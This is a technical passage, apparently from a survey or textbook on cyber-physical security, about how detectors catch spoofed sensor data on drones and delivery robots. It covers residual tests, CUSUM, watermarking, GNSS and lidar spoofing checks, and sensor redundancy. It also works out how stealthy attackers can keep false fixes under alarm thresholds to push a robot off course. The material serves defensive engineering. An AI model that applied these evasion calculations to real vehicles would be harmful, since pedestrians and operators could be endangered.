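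Whether measurements look consistent also depends on what the attacker controls. Choi and colleagues assume the attacker lacks at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its controller settings, or its current manoeuvre commands. Quinonez and colleagues assume a more capable attacker, but not one who can falsify all sensor and actuator signals at once. An attacker who could alter the delivery robot's wheel counts and satellite fixes together could make both show a steady 1 m/s along the pavement while the robot stood still, and the residual between them would be zero.

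## Attacks that stay below the alarm threshold

A residual test can detect an attack only if the measurements differ from the prediction. An attacker who controls only the delivery robot's satellite fixes cannot avoid creating a difference, but can keep it small enough to look like noise. The harm then depends on how quickly the small errors add up.

### Stealthy and undetectable attacks

A *stealthy attack* keeps a given detector below its alarm threshold. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, call an attack stealthy if, at every step $k$ after it begins,

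$$\|r_k\| < \delta_r + \delta_\alpha$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the largest average residual in normal operation, and $\delta_\alpha$ is a margin the engineer chooses to limit false alarms. The same attack can be stealthy against one detector but not another. For example, a spoofer who shifts the robot's residuals by 2 sigma goes unnoticed for 74 seconds on average under the 5-sigma test, but only 1.1 seconds under CUSUM.

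An *undetectable attack* evades every detector that uses the same model and the same measurements. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write $y(x, a, t)$ for the measurements at time $t$ when the machine starts in state $x$ under attack signal $a$. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ for which

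$$y(x_1, a, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

The attacked machine produces exactly the same measurements as an unattacked machine that started in a different state, so no statistical test on those measurements can tell the two apart.

If the satellite receiver is the robot's only sensor of absolute position, an attacker needs to control only that signal. A robot whose position fixes are all two metres too far left produces the same measurements as a robot that is two metres further left. A second absolute sensor, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, forces the attacker to falsify both. The robot also has some protection at the start of the attack, because its software has a position estimate from before the attack, and shifting the fixes by two metres in one step would cause a large residual.

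The attacker can introduce the error gradually instead. Teixeira and colleagues call this *bias injection*, and describe a false signal that approaches its final value $a_\infty$ through a smoothing filter:

$$a_{k+1} = \beta a_k + (1-\beta)\,a_\infty, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

A $\beta$ close to 1 makes the approach slow and the residual small. On the robot, the position estimate eventually follows the fixes completely, so the residual returns to zero however large the final bias is. A residual test therefore limits how fast the attacker can move the robot but not how far.

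### Replay, covert and zero-dynamics attacks

In a *replay attack*, the attacker records measurements during normal operation and later substitutes them for the live ones while disturbing the machine. Teixeira and colleagues note that the Stuxnet malware, which infected an industrial control system, had a replay mode. The attacker needs no model of the machine because the recording contains realistic motion and noise.

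Suppose the robot is driving along the middle of a straight pavement, and its controller removes a tenth of the estimated sideways displacement in each cycle. An intruder replays an earlier minute of sideways positions while pushing the robot towards the kerb. Let $D_k$ be the difference between the software's current prediction and its prediction at the same point in the recording. The filter moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the replayed fix, and the controller then removes a tenth of what remains, so

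$$D_{k+1} = 0.9 \times 0.9\, D_k = 0.81\, D_k$$

After ten fixes, or one second, only 12 per cent of the original difference is left. From then on the residuals are almost identical to those in the recording, which raised no alarm the first time. Replaying only some of the sensors is riskier for the attacker, because the others still measure what is happening.

A *covert attack* changes the commands and subtracts the effect of the change from the measurements. If the attacker adds $b_k$ to the commands of a linear system with matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, they compute

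$$x^a_{k+1} = A x^a_k + B b_k, \qquad \tilde y_k = y_k - C x^a_k$$

and send the controller $\tilde y_k$ in place of the genuine measurement $y_k$. With a perfect model, the controller receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. For example, an intruder could steer the robot towards the kerb at 20 cm/s and subtract that motion from its fixes and its gyroscope measurements. The robot would cross its half-metre clearance in 2.5 seconds.

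The attacker doesn't have to cancel the sideways motion exactly. If their model underestimates it by 10 per cent, a drift of 2 cm/s remains in the fixes. The residual settles at 2 cm, or 0.2 sigma, which is too small for any of the tests so far to detect. Getting access is harder, because the attacker has to alter every sensor that would show the sideways motion.

A *zero-dynamics attack* produces motion that the sensors do not register at all, so there is nothing to subtract. The attacker looks for a number $\nu$, a state $x_0$ and a command $g$ that satisfy

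$$(\nu I - A)\,x_0 = B g, \qquad C x_0 = 0$$

The command sequence $g\nu^k$ then makes the state follow $\nu^k x_0$, and by the second equation, this has no effect on the measurements. The hidden motion dies away if $|\nu|$ is below 1 and grows until something breaks if $|\nu|$ is above 1.

A reversing trailer is an example of hidden growth. Suppose a robot backs up at 0.5 m/s with a one-metre trailer and has no sensor at the hitch. Any angle between the robot and trailer grows by about 5 per cent from one fix to the next, so $\nu$ is about 1.05, and an angle of 2 degrees reaches 45 degrees in roughly six seconds. The robot can keep reversing in a straight line if the attacker's commands cancel the trailer's pull. However, the robot must swerve briefly to create the initial angle, and its sensors register the swerve. Teixeira and colleagues give a more general version of this caveat. The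 equations assume that the machine starts in state $x_0$, and a large difference from its actual state can reveal the attack. A sensor at the hitch deals with both this attack and trailers that fold up without an attacker.

These attacks require very different resources, according to Teixeira and colleagues:

| Attack | Knowledge of the machine | Signals the attacker reads | Signals the attacker changes |
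|---|---|---|---|
| Bias injection | Limited | None | Some sensors or commands |
| Replay | None for the replay itself | The sensors to be replayed | The same sensors, plus a way to disturb the machine |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact model of its motion | None | Commands |
| Covert | Complete, including controller and detector | All sensors and commands | All sensors and commands |

### How fast can an undetected attacker move the robot?

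An attacker who controls the delivery robot's position fixes and knows the position its software predicts can choose every residual exactly, without leaving a margin for noise. An intruder on the internal network might read the prediction directly, while a spoofer across the street would have to infer it.

The attacker evades the 5-sigma test by keeping each residual just under 0.5 m. Each fix moves the position estimate by a tenth of the residual, or 5 cm, and there are ten fixes a second. The controller steers against the apparent drift, so the robot moves the opposite way at 0.5 m/s and reaches the kerb in one second.

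Against CUSUM with an allowance of 1.3 sigma, a residual of 0.13 m leaves the sum unchanged. The attacker can hold it there indefinitely and move the robot at 0.13 m/s. Quinonez and colleagues derive a slightly faster attack, which first uses up the whole threshold. The first false fix is $h + b = 9.3$ sigma away from the prediction, and each later one is 1.3 sigma away. In general, the scaled residuals of $n$ fixes can add up to at most $h + nb$ without an alarm, so the undetected displacement is at most

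$$d_n = K\sigma\,(h + nb)$$

where $K = 0.1$ is the filter's gain and $\sigma = 0.1$ m is the residual's standard deviation. The threshold $h$ gives the attacker a single push, while the allowance $b$ sets the lasting speed. Raising $h$ from 8 to 10, which made false alarms at least 45 times rarer, gives the attacker only 2 cm more.

A lower allowance would help more, but it has to stay above the average size of ordinary noise, which is 0.8 sigma. An engineer can avoid this limit by keeping the sign of the residual and running two sums, one that accumulates $z - b$ and one that accumulates $-z - b$. Signed noise averages zero, so an allowance of 0.5 is enough. With $h = 16$, this signed CUSUM has a false-alarm interval of at least 120 hours and still detects an ordinary 2-sigma shift in about 1.1 seconds.

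The lower allowance makes the test less tolerant of small, constant errors. If the robot's steering is misaligned by just over one degree, the robot drifts sideways at 2 cm/s and the residual settles at 0.2 sigma. The signed test's guaranteed false-alarm interval then falls from over 120 hours to about 25 minutes. The unsigned CUSUM's guaranteed interval is still about 48 hours under the same bias.

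### Judging a detector by the harm it permits

Engineers often compare detectors by the share of attacks they catch at a given false-alarm rate. As Quinonez and colleagues point out, that comparison is meaningless for stealthy attacks, because every detector catches none of them. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring the greatest harm that an undetected attacker can do and relating it to the average time between false alarms. Applied to the robot, their approach gives:

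| Test on the robot's residuals | Average time between false alarms | Undetected displacement in 10 seconds | Time to reach the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single residual, 3 sigma | 37 seconds | 3.0 m | 1.7 seconds |
| Single residual, 5 sigma | 48 hours | 5.0 m | 1.0 second |
| CUSUM, $b = 1.3$, $h = 8$ | at least 110 hours | 1.4 m | 3.2 seconds |
| Signed CUSUM, $b = 0.5$, $h = 16$ | at least 120 hours | 0.7 m | 6.8 seconds |

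None of the four tests keeps the robot off the kerb forever, so the robot also needs a trustworthy position from another source at regular intervals. If a camera recognises a known landmark every five seconds, the signed CUSUM limits the undetected displacement between landmarks to 41 cm, which is within the clearance, while the unsigned CUSUM allows 73 cm, which exceeds it. Choosing a detector by the displacement it allows ties its settings to a physical distance and lets the engineer work out how often the robot needs the second source.

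The attack has two weaknesses that the table does not show. Genuine residuals scatter, so a test of their spread would reveal a residual of exactly 1.3 sigma at every fix, but an attacker who imitates the usual scatter can still move the robot at about 0.12 m/s. The robot's heading is harder to disguise, because a robot driving at 1 m/s must point about 7 degrees away from the line of the pavement to move sideways at 0.13 m/s. A compass and a map could reveal this.

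### Experiments on drones and rovers

In *Out of Control* (2019), Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman tested stealthy attacks on simulated vehicles, a real drone and a real rover. In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), they extended the tests to eight vehicles, three of them real. The vehicles had two detectors, one based on the control invariants of Choi and colleagues and the other on an extended Kalman filter (EKF). Both detectors added up errors over a fixed window.

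The researchers assumed an attacker who can read the control inputs and outputs and replace software libraries on the vehicle. The attacker cannot change the firmware or gain full control of the operating system, and does not know the vehicle's physical properties. Data from five to seven missions were enough for the attacker to fit a copy of the motion model and work out the detectors' thresholds and windows.

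The attack used false satellite and gyroscope data to put a Pixhawk drone an average of 11 m off course on 50 m missions monitored by the control-invariant detector. A much lighter Sky-viper drone ended up 15 m off course. Under the EKF detector, which had tighter thresholds, the deviations were 8 m and 13 m. In simulation, Dash and colleagues moved a drone 160 m off course over 5 km by attacking its position and attitude control together. That is about 3 per cent of the distance, compared with 16 to 30 per cent on the short flights of the two real drones, so the short-flight percentages do not apply to long deliveries.

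The thresholds were loose because the detector's model, unlike the vehicle's controller, did not adapt to noise and changes of flight mode, so its predictions were sometimes far off without any attack. When a drone switched from level flight to landing, its angle could differ from the prediction by as much as 14 degrees. An attack timed for such switches caused crashes in 8 of 15 flights with real drones and 24 of 30 simulated ones. Another attack withheld gyroscope measurements for short periods, which lengthened missions by 30 to 68 per cent without triggering an alarm.

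Tighter thresholds reduced the harm. In a simulation, a rover with the much stricter settings that Choi and colleagues had used for a different model deviated only 4 m over 50 m. The researchers suggested separate thresholds for each flight mode but did not test them. In some runs, a large false value made the drone overshoot so far that its built-in fail-safe landed it. This ended the attack on the drone's route, though an attacker might also exploit a forced landing.

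Quinonez and colleagues designed SAVIOR with stealthy attackers in mind. In one comparison, they falsified a drone's altitude readings for 20 seconds, keeping the error just within the detector's limit. The drone crashed under the older linear detector with a time window. Under SAVIOR, its altitude changed slowly and it recovered when the attack ended. SAVIOR also took less than 0.1 seconds to detect a false gyroscope signal that the linear detector missed, because SAVIOR's better model allowed a lower threshold.

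Dash and colleagues then attacked SAVIOR themselves. They still pushed vehicles off their routes without triggering an alarm, but only about half as far as with the other two detectors. Both groups found that SAVIOR was an improvement, but their results also suggest that withstanding one 20-second attack on altitude is not enough to call a detector secure.

### Evading learned detectors

A neural network trained on normal motion also has an alarm threshold, and an attacker can look for false measurements that stay below it. The simplest way is to send data that the network has learned to treat as normal, such as replayed lidar scans, which Rivera and colleagues' autoencoder missed in every run.

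An attacker with a copy of the detector could try many false scans on it, keep those with a low reconstruction error, and choose the one that misleads the robot most. Even passing a crude false scan through the copy might make the scan less conspicuous, because an autoencoder reproduces normal-looking scans best. The attacker would still have to reproduce the result with laser pulses or have access to the data inside the machine.

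Such an attack is easier if the detector watches only one sensor, because the false measurements don't have to agree with those from other sensors. Dash and colleagues expect any detector with a threshold to be vulnerable, including several that learn their rules from data, but they tested only the control-based ones. The size of the gap would depend on how much harm the accepted measurements can cause, so the comparison by Urbina and colleagues is as useful for a neural network as for CUSUM.

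### Physical watermarks

Replay works because the attacker can know in advance which measurements will look normal. A *physical watermark* is a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands and keeps secret. The signal affects the machine's motion and therefore its live measurements, while a recording contains the effect of an older signal. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) presents the method as a response to Stuxnet-style replay attacks. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) uses it to detect counterfeit sensor outputs.

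Suppose the delivery robot's controller adds a random sideways step $e_k$, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, in each cycle. The software knows the step and includes it in the prediction. If the next fix is genuine, the step appears in both the prediction and the measurement and cancels out of the residual. If the fix is a replay, only the prediction has moved, so the residual contains $-e_{k-1}$. A simple test averages the product of the two:

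$$T_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k\, e_{k-1}$$

With genuine fixes, $T_N$ approaches zero. Under a replay it approaches $-\sigma_e^2$. Noise makes the average uncertain by $\sigma_r\sigma_e/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma_r$ is the residual's standard deviation, so separating the two cases by five standard deviations takes

$$N = 25\,\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_e^2}$$

measurements. For 1 cm steps and a residual of 10 cm, that is 2,500 fixes, or more than four minutes. The software could shorten this to about a minute and a half by also using the lasting effect of earlier steps on the prediction. That is still far too slow to keep the robot off the kerb.

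The watermark also makes the robot less steady. With 1 cm steps, the robot's path wanders by about 2.3 cm around the middle of the pavement, and the robot has to change direction by about 6 degrees ten times a second. Doubling the step size cuts the detection time to a quarter but doubles the wandering. In *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, Liu, Yan and colleagues treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem and look for the watermark that best balances detection and control performance.

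A watermark works better with a more precise sensor. If the controller randomly varies the steering angle by half a degree, the robot's turning rate changes by about 1 degree a second. If noise and bumps disturb the gyroscope reading by half a degree a second, the same formula gives about seven measurements, which take less than a second at a rate of ten per second. On this robot, a watermark could therefore protect the gyroscope well but the satellite fixes poorly.

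Wind complicates the test because it also moves the vehicle without a command. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) simulates a car that keeps its lane at 10 m/s in gusts that persist from one time step to the next. The watermark test could tell whether there was an attack only when it included a model of the wind. The watermark had a variance of 0.5 for both steering and acceleration. If the units are metres and seconds, the acceleration command varied by about 0.7 m/s² twenty times a second, which passengers would probably feel.

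Changes of speed and direction cause a similar problem. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) simulates a car following a route on which noise increases with speed. In all 100 simulations, the score from a test designed for constant conditions rose and fell with the manoeuvres, even without an attack. A version that recalculated the expected noise along the route kept the score steady and quickly detected a replay attack. Both papers rely on an accurate model of the disturbances, which is easier to have in simulations because the researchers generate the disturbances themselves.

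### Which attackers defeat a watermark?

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for a linear system, adding a secret signal, or watermark, never makes an undetectable attack detectable. The effects of the watermark and the attack on the measurements add up, so an attack that had no visible effect before the watermark was added has none afterwards, even if the attacker does not know the watermark. A covert attacker subtracts only the effect of their own commands, which leaves the watermark intact in the measurements. The trailer's hitch angle likewise remains invisible however the robot varies its steering.

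Slow bias injection also passes the correlation test. If a spoofer adds a gradually increasing offset to the robot's genuine position, the false fix still contains every random step. The attacker who places each fix 1.3 sigma from the current prediction passes as well, because the prediction already includes the watermark. The watermark does rule out replaying a plain recording, since it forces an attacker to use live information.

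Watermark detection also depends on keeping the watermark secret. An intruder who can read the final commands to the motors knows the watermark and, with a good model of the robot, can generate false measurements that contain the watermark's effect. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* finds limitations in an earlier watermark detector under a new model of the adversary. The paper proposes a scheme with multiple watermarks and tests it in numerical simulations.

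Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss another defence, the *moving target*, in which the defender changes the system's dynamics. This makes the attacker's model out of date, so a covert attack no longer exactly cancels its own effect on the sensor readings. The change would have to be large to expose the attack on the delivery robot, because an attacker steering it towards the kerb at 20 cm/s could misjudge its motion by more than half before the unsigned CUSUM began to accumulate the error. A slower attacker could misjudge it by an even larger fraction.

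## Telling a genuine sensor signal from a false one

Residual tests and watermarks rely on the numbers a sensor reports. A careful attacker can keep those numbers close to the prediction, but a spoofer outside the machine still has to send a physical signal, such as a radio wave or a laser pulse. A monitor can check where that signal comes from, how strong it is and when it arrives, even when the resulting position looks normal.

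Checking a sensor's signal directly requires access to the raw signal. If the sensor transmits, a monitor can also challenge it by changing the transmitted signal and checking that the echo changes too, much as a physical watermark tests the whole machine. A monitor can compare any sensor with others that measure the same thing, but this works only if enough of the others are giving genuine readings.

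### Where a satellite signal comes from

Navigation satellites occupy different parts of the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its false signals from one antenna. Two antennas on the robot can reveal this. A signal that arrives at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the antennas reaches one slightly before the other, which shifts the phase of its wave by

$$\Delta\varphi = 360^\circ \cdot \frac{d}{\lambda}\cos\theta$$

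where $d$ is the distance between the antennas and $\lambda$ is the wavelength, about 19 cm for the main civil GPS signal. With the antennas 9.5 cm apart, a satellite at 30 degrees produces a phase shift of 156 degrees and one at 80 degrees a shift of 31 degrees. If a single transmitter at 70 degrees imitates both satellites, both shifts are 62 degrees. To reproduce the genuine pattern, an attacker would need several transmitters in suitable places.

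A single antenna can provide similar evidence if it changes orientation, because it receives better from some directions than from others. Tilting it changes the strengths of genuine satellite signals by different amounts, but changes the strengths of all spoofed signals from one transmitter by the same factor. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) presents a detector that looks for this effect in the ratio of signal strength to noise. The method suits a drone, which banks as it flies, better than a robot that stays level on the pavement.

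Drones that fly together can act as a set of widely spaced antennas. However, comparing their calculated positions does not reveal a spoofer who shifts every drone by the same amount, because their relative positions stay the same. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and uses absolute anchors, which are references that the spoofer cannot shift along with the swarm.

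*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks instead for evidence that the transmitter is close. A satellite's wavefronts are practically flat by the time they reach the swarm, but those from a nearby transmitter are curved. For a swarm 300 m across and a transmitter 5 km away, the curvature delays the signal at the edges by the equivalent of about 2 m. In the paper's simulations, the strength of the evidence fell with the square of the transmitter's distance and was about 123 times as great for a 300 m swarm as for a 90 m swarm. These results imply that the larger swarm can detect a transmitter about 11 times further away. Because the test depends on the swarm's width, it is of little use to a single small robot.

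### Power, clocks and signatures

A spoofer usually has to overpower the satellite signals to capture a receiver, so a sudden rise in signal strength is a warning. A careful attacker raises the power only slightly, but this is hard to maintain while the robot moves. If the robot takes ten seconds to drive from 10 m to 20 m away from a transmitter, the received power falls to a quarter in that time, whereas the power from a satellite 20,000 km away hardly changes. An attacker who follows the robot at a constant distance avoids this check.

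The false and genuine signals also distort each other while they overlap. The receiver finds a satellite by sliding a copy of that satellite's code along the incoming signal until the two match, which produces a symmetrical peak. If the genuine and false signals arrive with slightly different delays, the peak becomes lopsided. However, a reflection from a glass façade has the same effect. The distortion also disappears once the false signal has moved far enough from the genuine one, so a monitor that starts checking after the takeover will detect a symmetrical peak.

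The receiver's clock provides evidence for longer. A receiver calculates its clock error together with its position, from one equation per satellite:

$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - p\rVert + c\,t_b$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured distance to satellite $i$, $s_i$ the satellite's position, $p$ the receiver's position, $t_b$ the clock error and $c$ the speed of light. Suppose a repeater 40 m from the robot rebroadcasts the genuine signals. The receiver calculates the repeater's position instead of its own. All the satellite signals share the last 40 m of the path, so it appears as a clock error of 133 nanoseconds. If the receiver knows its clock's drift to one part in ten million, the clock error can differ from its predicted value by only 10 nanoseconds between fixes, and the jump is obvious. A spoofer who first aligns the false signals with the genuine ones avoids the jump and can then add delay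 slowly enough to resemble the drift of a clock that is warming up.

Galileo signs its navigation messages using a scheme called OSNMA (open service navigation message authentication). It sends an authentication code with the navigation data and discloses the key for checking the code only later. The receiver stores both the data and the code until the key arrives. To forge a valid code, an attacker would need the key before Galileo discloses it.

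This scheme requires the receiver to have its own roughly correct clock, because anyone can produce valid codes once the key is public. But a clock accurate to within a few seconds cannot reveal a 100-nanosecond rebroadcast delay, which changes a measured distance by 30 m, so OSNMA cannot replace the checks on direction and clock error. Because the receiver must wait for the key, a robot may also act on false data before the check fails.

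### The Oak Ridge detector

Most of these checks work only if the attack is crude, such as too strong or too abrupt. The US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed a portable detector for trucks that it says works without such clues. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks*, the device detects spoofing in real time while moving, whether the attacker falsifies all or only some of the satellite signals. It can tell false signals from genuine ones of the same strength and needs no trusted reference.

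Chip.pl's *Nie uwierzysz, jak ważna jest ta technologia* (2026) describes a detector that uses a software-defined radio to digitise the raw radio signal and a graphics processor to analyse it as it arrives. The detector doesn't need to know which satellites should be overhead. It also works without the vehicle's GPS receiver, so capturing the receiver doesn't give a spoofer control of the detector.

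How well it works is harder to judge, because the performance claims are the laboratory's own and Help Net Security reports no detection rate, false-alarm interval or detection delay. A truck crossing a city meets many reflections, so the false-alarm interval would matter at least as much as the ability to detect equal-strength signals.

### Pulses that an attacker cannot predict

A lidar calculates distance from the time between a laser pulse and its echo, at 15 cm per nanosecond. An attacker who knows when the next pulse will leave can time a false echo to imitate an object at a chosen distance. If the lidar randomly fires each pulse up to 100 nanoseconds early or late, the false echoes scatter over 30 m and no longer form an object.

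The lidar can also give its pulses a fingerprint. For example, it can send them in pairs, with a secret gap that changes from one measurement to the next, and discard any echo with the wrong gap. If there are 16 possible gaps, an attacker who guesses will get about one in 16 false points accepted. A radar can similarly vary its waveform, for example by changing the starting frequency of each sweep.

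Neither measure stops a device that receives each pulse and sends back a copy, because the copy has the right timing and fingerprint. However, the device cannot send the copy before the pulse arrives, so the false object cannot appear closer than the device. If the device is 20 m away and its electronics take 50 nanoseconds to respond, the false object can appear no closer than 27.5 m.

False objects also tend to have the wrong shape. According to Zhang and colleagues, the practical constraints on lidar spoofing include a limited number of injected points and a narrow range of injection angles. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart should register a car 1.8 m wide as about 51 points per scan line at 10 m and about 13 at 40 m. An apparent car at 10 m with only 13 points per scan line is either mostly hidden behind something or not a car.

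A solid car also blocks the view of whatever is behind it. If beams that should hit the car return echoes from the wall beyond, the monitor can find the contradiction in a single scan. These checks need no second sensor or hardware changes. But they can fail on real objects that are sparse or partly transparent, such as a wire fence, and rain or a dark surface can remove genuine points.

### Switching the transmitter off

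PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication, uses a simpler challenge. An active sensor, one that transmits a signal and measures its echo, briefly stops transmitting at a random moment. In cycle $k$ the received signal is

$$y_k = c_k\,g_k + a_k + n_k$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 when the sensor transmits and 0 when it is silent, $g_k$ is the genuine echo, $a_k$ is the attacker's signal and $n_k$ is ordinary noise. When the sensor is silent, there is no genuine echo, so any signal clearly above the noise must come from elsewhere.

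Suppose the delivery robot has an ultrasonic distance sensor that sends 20 pulses a second and skips one in 20 at random. The monitor then gets one challenge a second on average, and the sensor loses 5 per cent of its measurements. The skipped pulses have to be random, because an attacker could learn a regular pattern and stop transmitting at the same moments.

An attacker may also try to stop transmitting whenever the sensor goes silent, but the false signal continues until their equipment registers the silence. The challenge works if the sensor samples the signal during this delay, so detecting a faster attacker requires a faster sensor. PyCRA's silences don't expose a device that sends a copy only when it receives a pulse, because the device automatically falls silent when the sensor does. However, the limit on how close the false object can appear still applies to such a device.

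An echo that remains when the sensor's transmitter is switched off is suspicious but does not prove an attack, because another robot's ultrasonic sensor could produce it by accident. The method also does not work for cameras, satellite receivers and other passive sensors, because they do not transmit.

### How many sensors does it take?

Comparing sensors with one another depends on redundancy. A set of sensors has *redundancy* $r$ for a quantity if the remaining sensors still determine the quantity after any $r$ are removed. Three sensors that each measure the robot's position have redundancy 2, because any one of them is enough.

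Assume for now that the sensors have no noise and that an attacker falsifies up to $q$ of them. With a redundancy of at least $q$, a monitor can always detect a falsification, because the genuine sensors still determine the quantity and a false measurement contradicts them. The monitor needs a redundancy of at least $2q$ to identify the false sensors and recover the true value. With $p$ sensors measuring the same quantity, the redundancy is $p-1$, so one genuine sensor is enough to detect a falsification, but the monitor can identify the false sensors only if they are a minority.

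Suppose a robot's satellite receiver and camera both put it two metres left of where its lidar does. An attacker could have falsified the lidar, or could have falsified both the receiver and the camera by the same amount. The measurements are identical in the two cases. A majority vote accepts the receiver and camera, so in the second case it rejects the only genuine sensor.

A better voting scheme can't solve this problem. The monitor's designer has to assume something about the attacker, such as that falsifying two different kinds of sensor at once is too difficult. The designer should therefore count only sensors that an attacker would have to falsify separately, so two satellite receivers count as one.

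Fawzi and colleagues gave the general result for moving systems in 2014, in their work on secure state estimation. They considered a linear system

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + e_k$$

in which $e_k$ is the attacker's addition to the measurements. It can take any value, but it affects only a fixed set of at most $q$ sensors. (Known commands make no difference, because the monitor can subtract their effect.) The monitor can recover the state if and only if, for every nonzero difference $v$ between two possible starting states,

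$$\bigl|\{\, i : C_i A^k v \neq 0 \text{ for some } k \,\}\bigr| > 2q$$

where $C_i$ is the row of $C$ for sensor $i$. In words, more than $2q$ sensors must measure something different in the two cases, at some point during the observation period.

To see why, suppose only $2q$ sensors distinguish state 1 from state 2. In state 1, an attacker could make $q$ of those sensors report what they would in state 2. In state 2, an attacker could make the other $q$ report what they would in state 1. All the readings are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which state the system is in.

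The condition shows that counting sensors can be misleading. Suppose the robot has a satellite receiver, a camera that recognises landmarks, and wheel sensors. Two starting states that differ only in position produce the same wheel speeds, so only the receiver and the camera distinguish them. Two is not more than $2q$ for any $q$ above zero. Although the robot has three sensors, the monitor can therefore detect that either the receiver or the camera is false but cannot identify which one. Adding a lidar that matches walls to a map raises the number of sensors that distinguish position to three, which is enough to identify one false position sensor.

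### Comparing movement over several seconds

Real sensors are noisy, so a stealthy attacker can push the delivery robot sideways at 0.13 m/s without triggering the unsigned CUSUM test. The residuals stay small because each prediction starts from an estimate that earlier false position fixes have moved.

A second position track that uses only the wheel sensors doesn't have this weakness. The difference in how far the left and right wheels roll shows how the robot turns. After ten seconds, the satellite fixes still place the robot in the middle of the pavement, but the wheel track shows that it has moved 1.3 m sideways.

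The normal spread of this gap is much smaller. Two fixes with 9.5 cm of noise each contribute 0.13 m, and the wheels, which add an independent error of 1 cm in each of 100 cycles, contribute 0.1 m. Together these give

$$\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.17 \text{ m}$$

so the gap is nearly eight standard deviations. Unfortunately, the robot reaches the kerb after about four seconds. The monitor can act earlier by averaging the last ten fixes and comparing them with the average of ten from before the attack. Three seconds into the attack, the averaged gap is about 0.33 m against a spread of 0.07 m, or more than four standard deviations, and the robot still has 11 cm of clearance.

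Comparing over a longer period can reveal slower attacks, because the gap grows in proportion to time while the wheels' random error grows only with the square root of time. Heading error limits how slow an attack this can detect. If the robot's heading is wrong by one degree, its wheel-based position drifts sideways by 1.7 cm every second, and spoofing that moves the robot no faster than that is hard to distinguish from poor calibration.

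An independent heading source also helps with control. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, simulated how a drone responds to the spoofing patterns now seen around the world, most commonly circular tracks. Some patterns made the drone crash, and an independent heading source helped prevent this.

As with the residual on ice, the gap does not show whether the wheels or the satellite fixes are wrong.

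### Comparing a camera with a lidar

Two sensors that measure the same position directly allow a stricter check than wheels and satellite fixes do. Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Reality*, built one for vehicles that follow each other closely in a platoon. The following vehicle measures the distance and sideways offset of the one ahead with both a camera and a lidar. The camera derives distance from the apparent size of an object of known height:

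$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{real height} \times \text{focal length in pixels}}{\text{height in the image in pixels}}$$

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a plate 20 cm tall that appears 100 pixels tall in the image is 2 m away. The monitor subtracts the camera's distance estimate from the lidar's, does the same for the sideways offsets, and runs a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test on the size of each difference.

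Quinonez and colleagues show that a slow attack on one sensor can pass SAVIOR, a detector some of them had developed earlier. Comparing sensors detects the attack, because the false camera position moves away from the lidar position, which the attacker has not altered. Unlike a residual test, this comparison limits the total error, because an attacker who keeps the difference at the CUSUM's allowance can move the camera position only that far from the lidar position.

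The researchers keep SAVIOR running on both sensors because it handles abrupt attacks well and can identify which sensor is under attack. When SAVIOR misses a slow attack, the comparison shows only that the camera and lidar disagree, not which one is wrong. The design also assumes that the attacker falsifies only one sensor. An attacker who moved both measurements together, at a speed a real vehicle could reach, would go undetected.

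### Genuine measurements at the wrong time

Comparing two sensors works only if their measurements come from the same moment. If lidar data arrives 0.2 seconds late, a pedestrian crossing the road at 1.5 m/s appears 30 cm behind their position in the camera image. Neither a pulse fingerprint nor a check of object shapes will reveal the problem, because the measurements are genuine and only their timing is wrong.

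*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, presents an attack of this kind, called DejaVu. It exploits weaknesses in sensor synchronisation to introduce small delays that degrade the perception model's output. The dissertation's defence, Aion, uses dynamic time warping to check whether the streams from different sensors remain consistent in time.

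Dynamic time warping looks for the best way to match two sequences when one may lag behind the other or run at an uneven pace. Let $m(i,j)$ be the mismatch between camera frame $i$ and lidar frame $j$. The lowest total mismatch up to that pair is

$$D(i,j) = m(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The three options advance the camera sequence, the lidar sequence or both. In normal operation, the best match pairs camera frame 10 with lidar frame 10. If the lidar is two frames late, camera frame 10 fits lidar frame 12 better, and the size of the shift shows the delay.

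The method works only when something in the scene moves. When the robot waits on an empty pavement, every frame looks the same and all matches fit equally well, so the monitor can't detect a delay. The delay does no harm until something moves, but the monitor then needs several frames to detect it. A fixed delay from a slow cable or an overloaded processor produces the same shift as an attack, although an engineer can measure and remove most such delays beforehand.

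### Why sensor fusion is not detection

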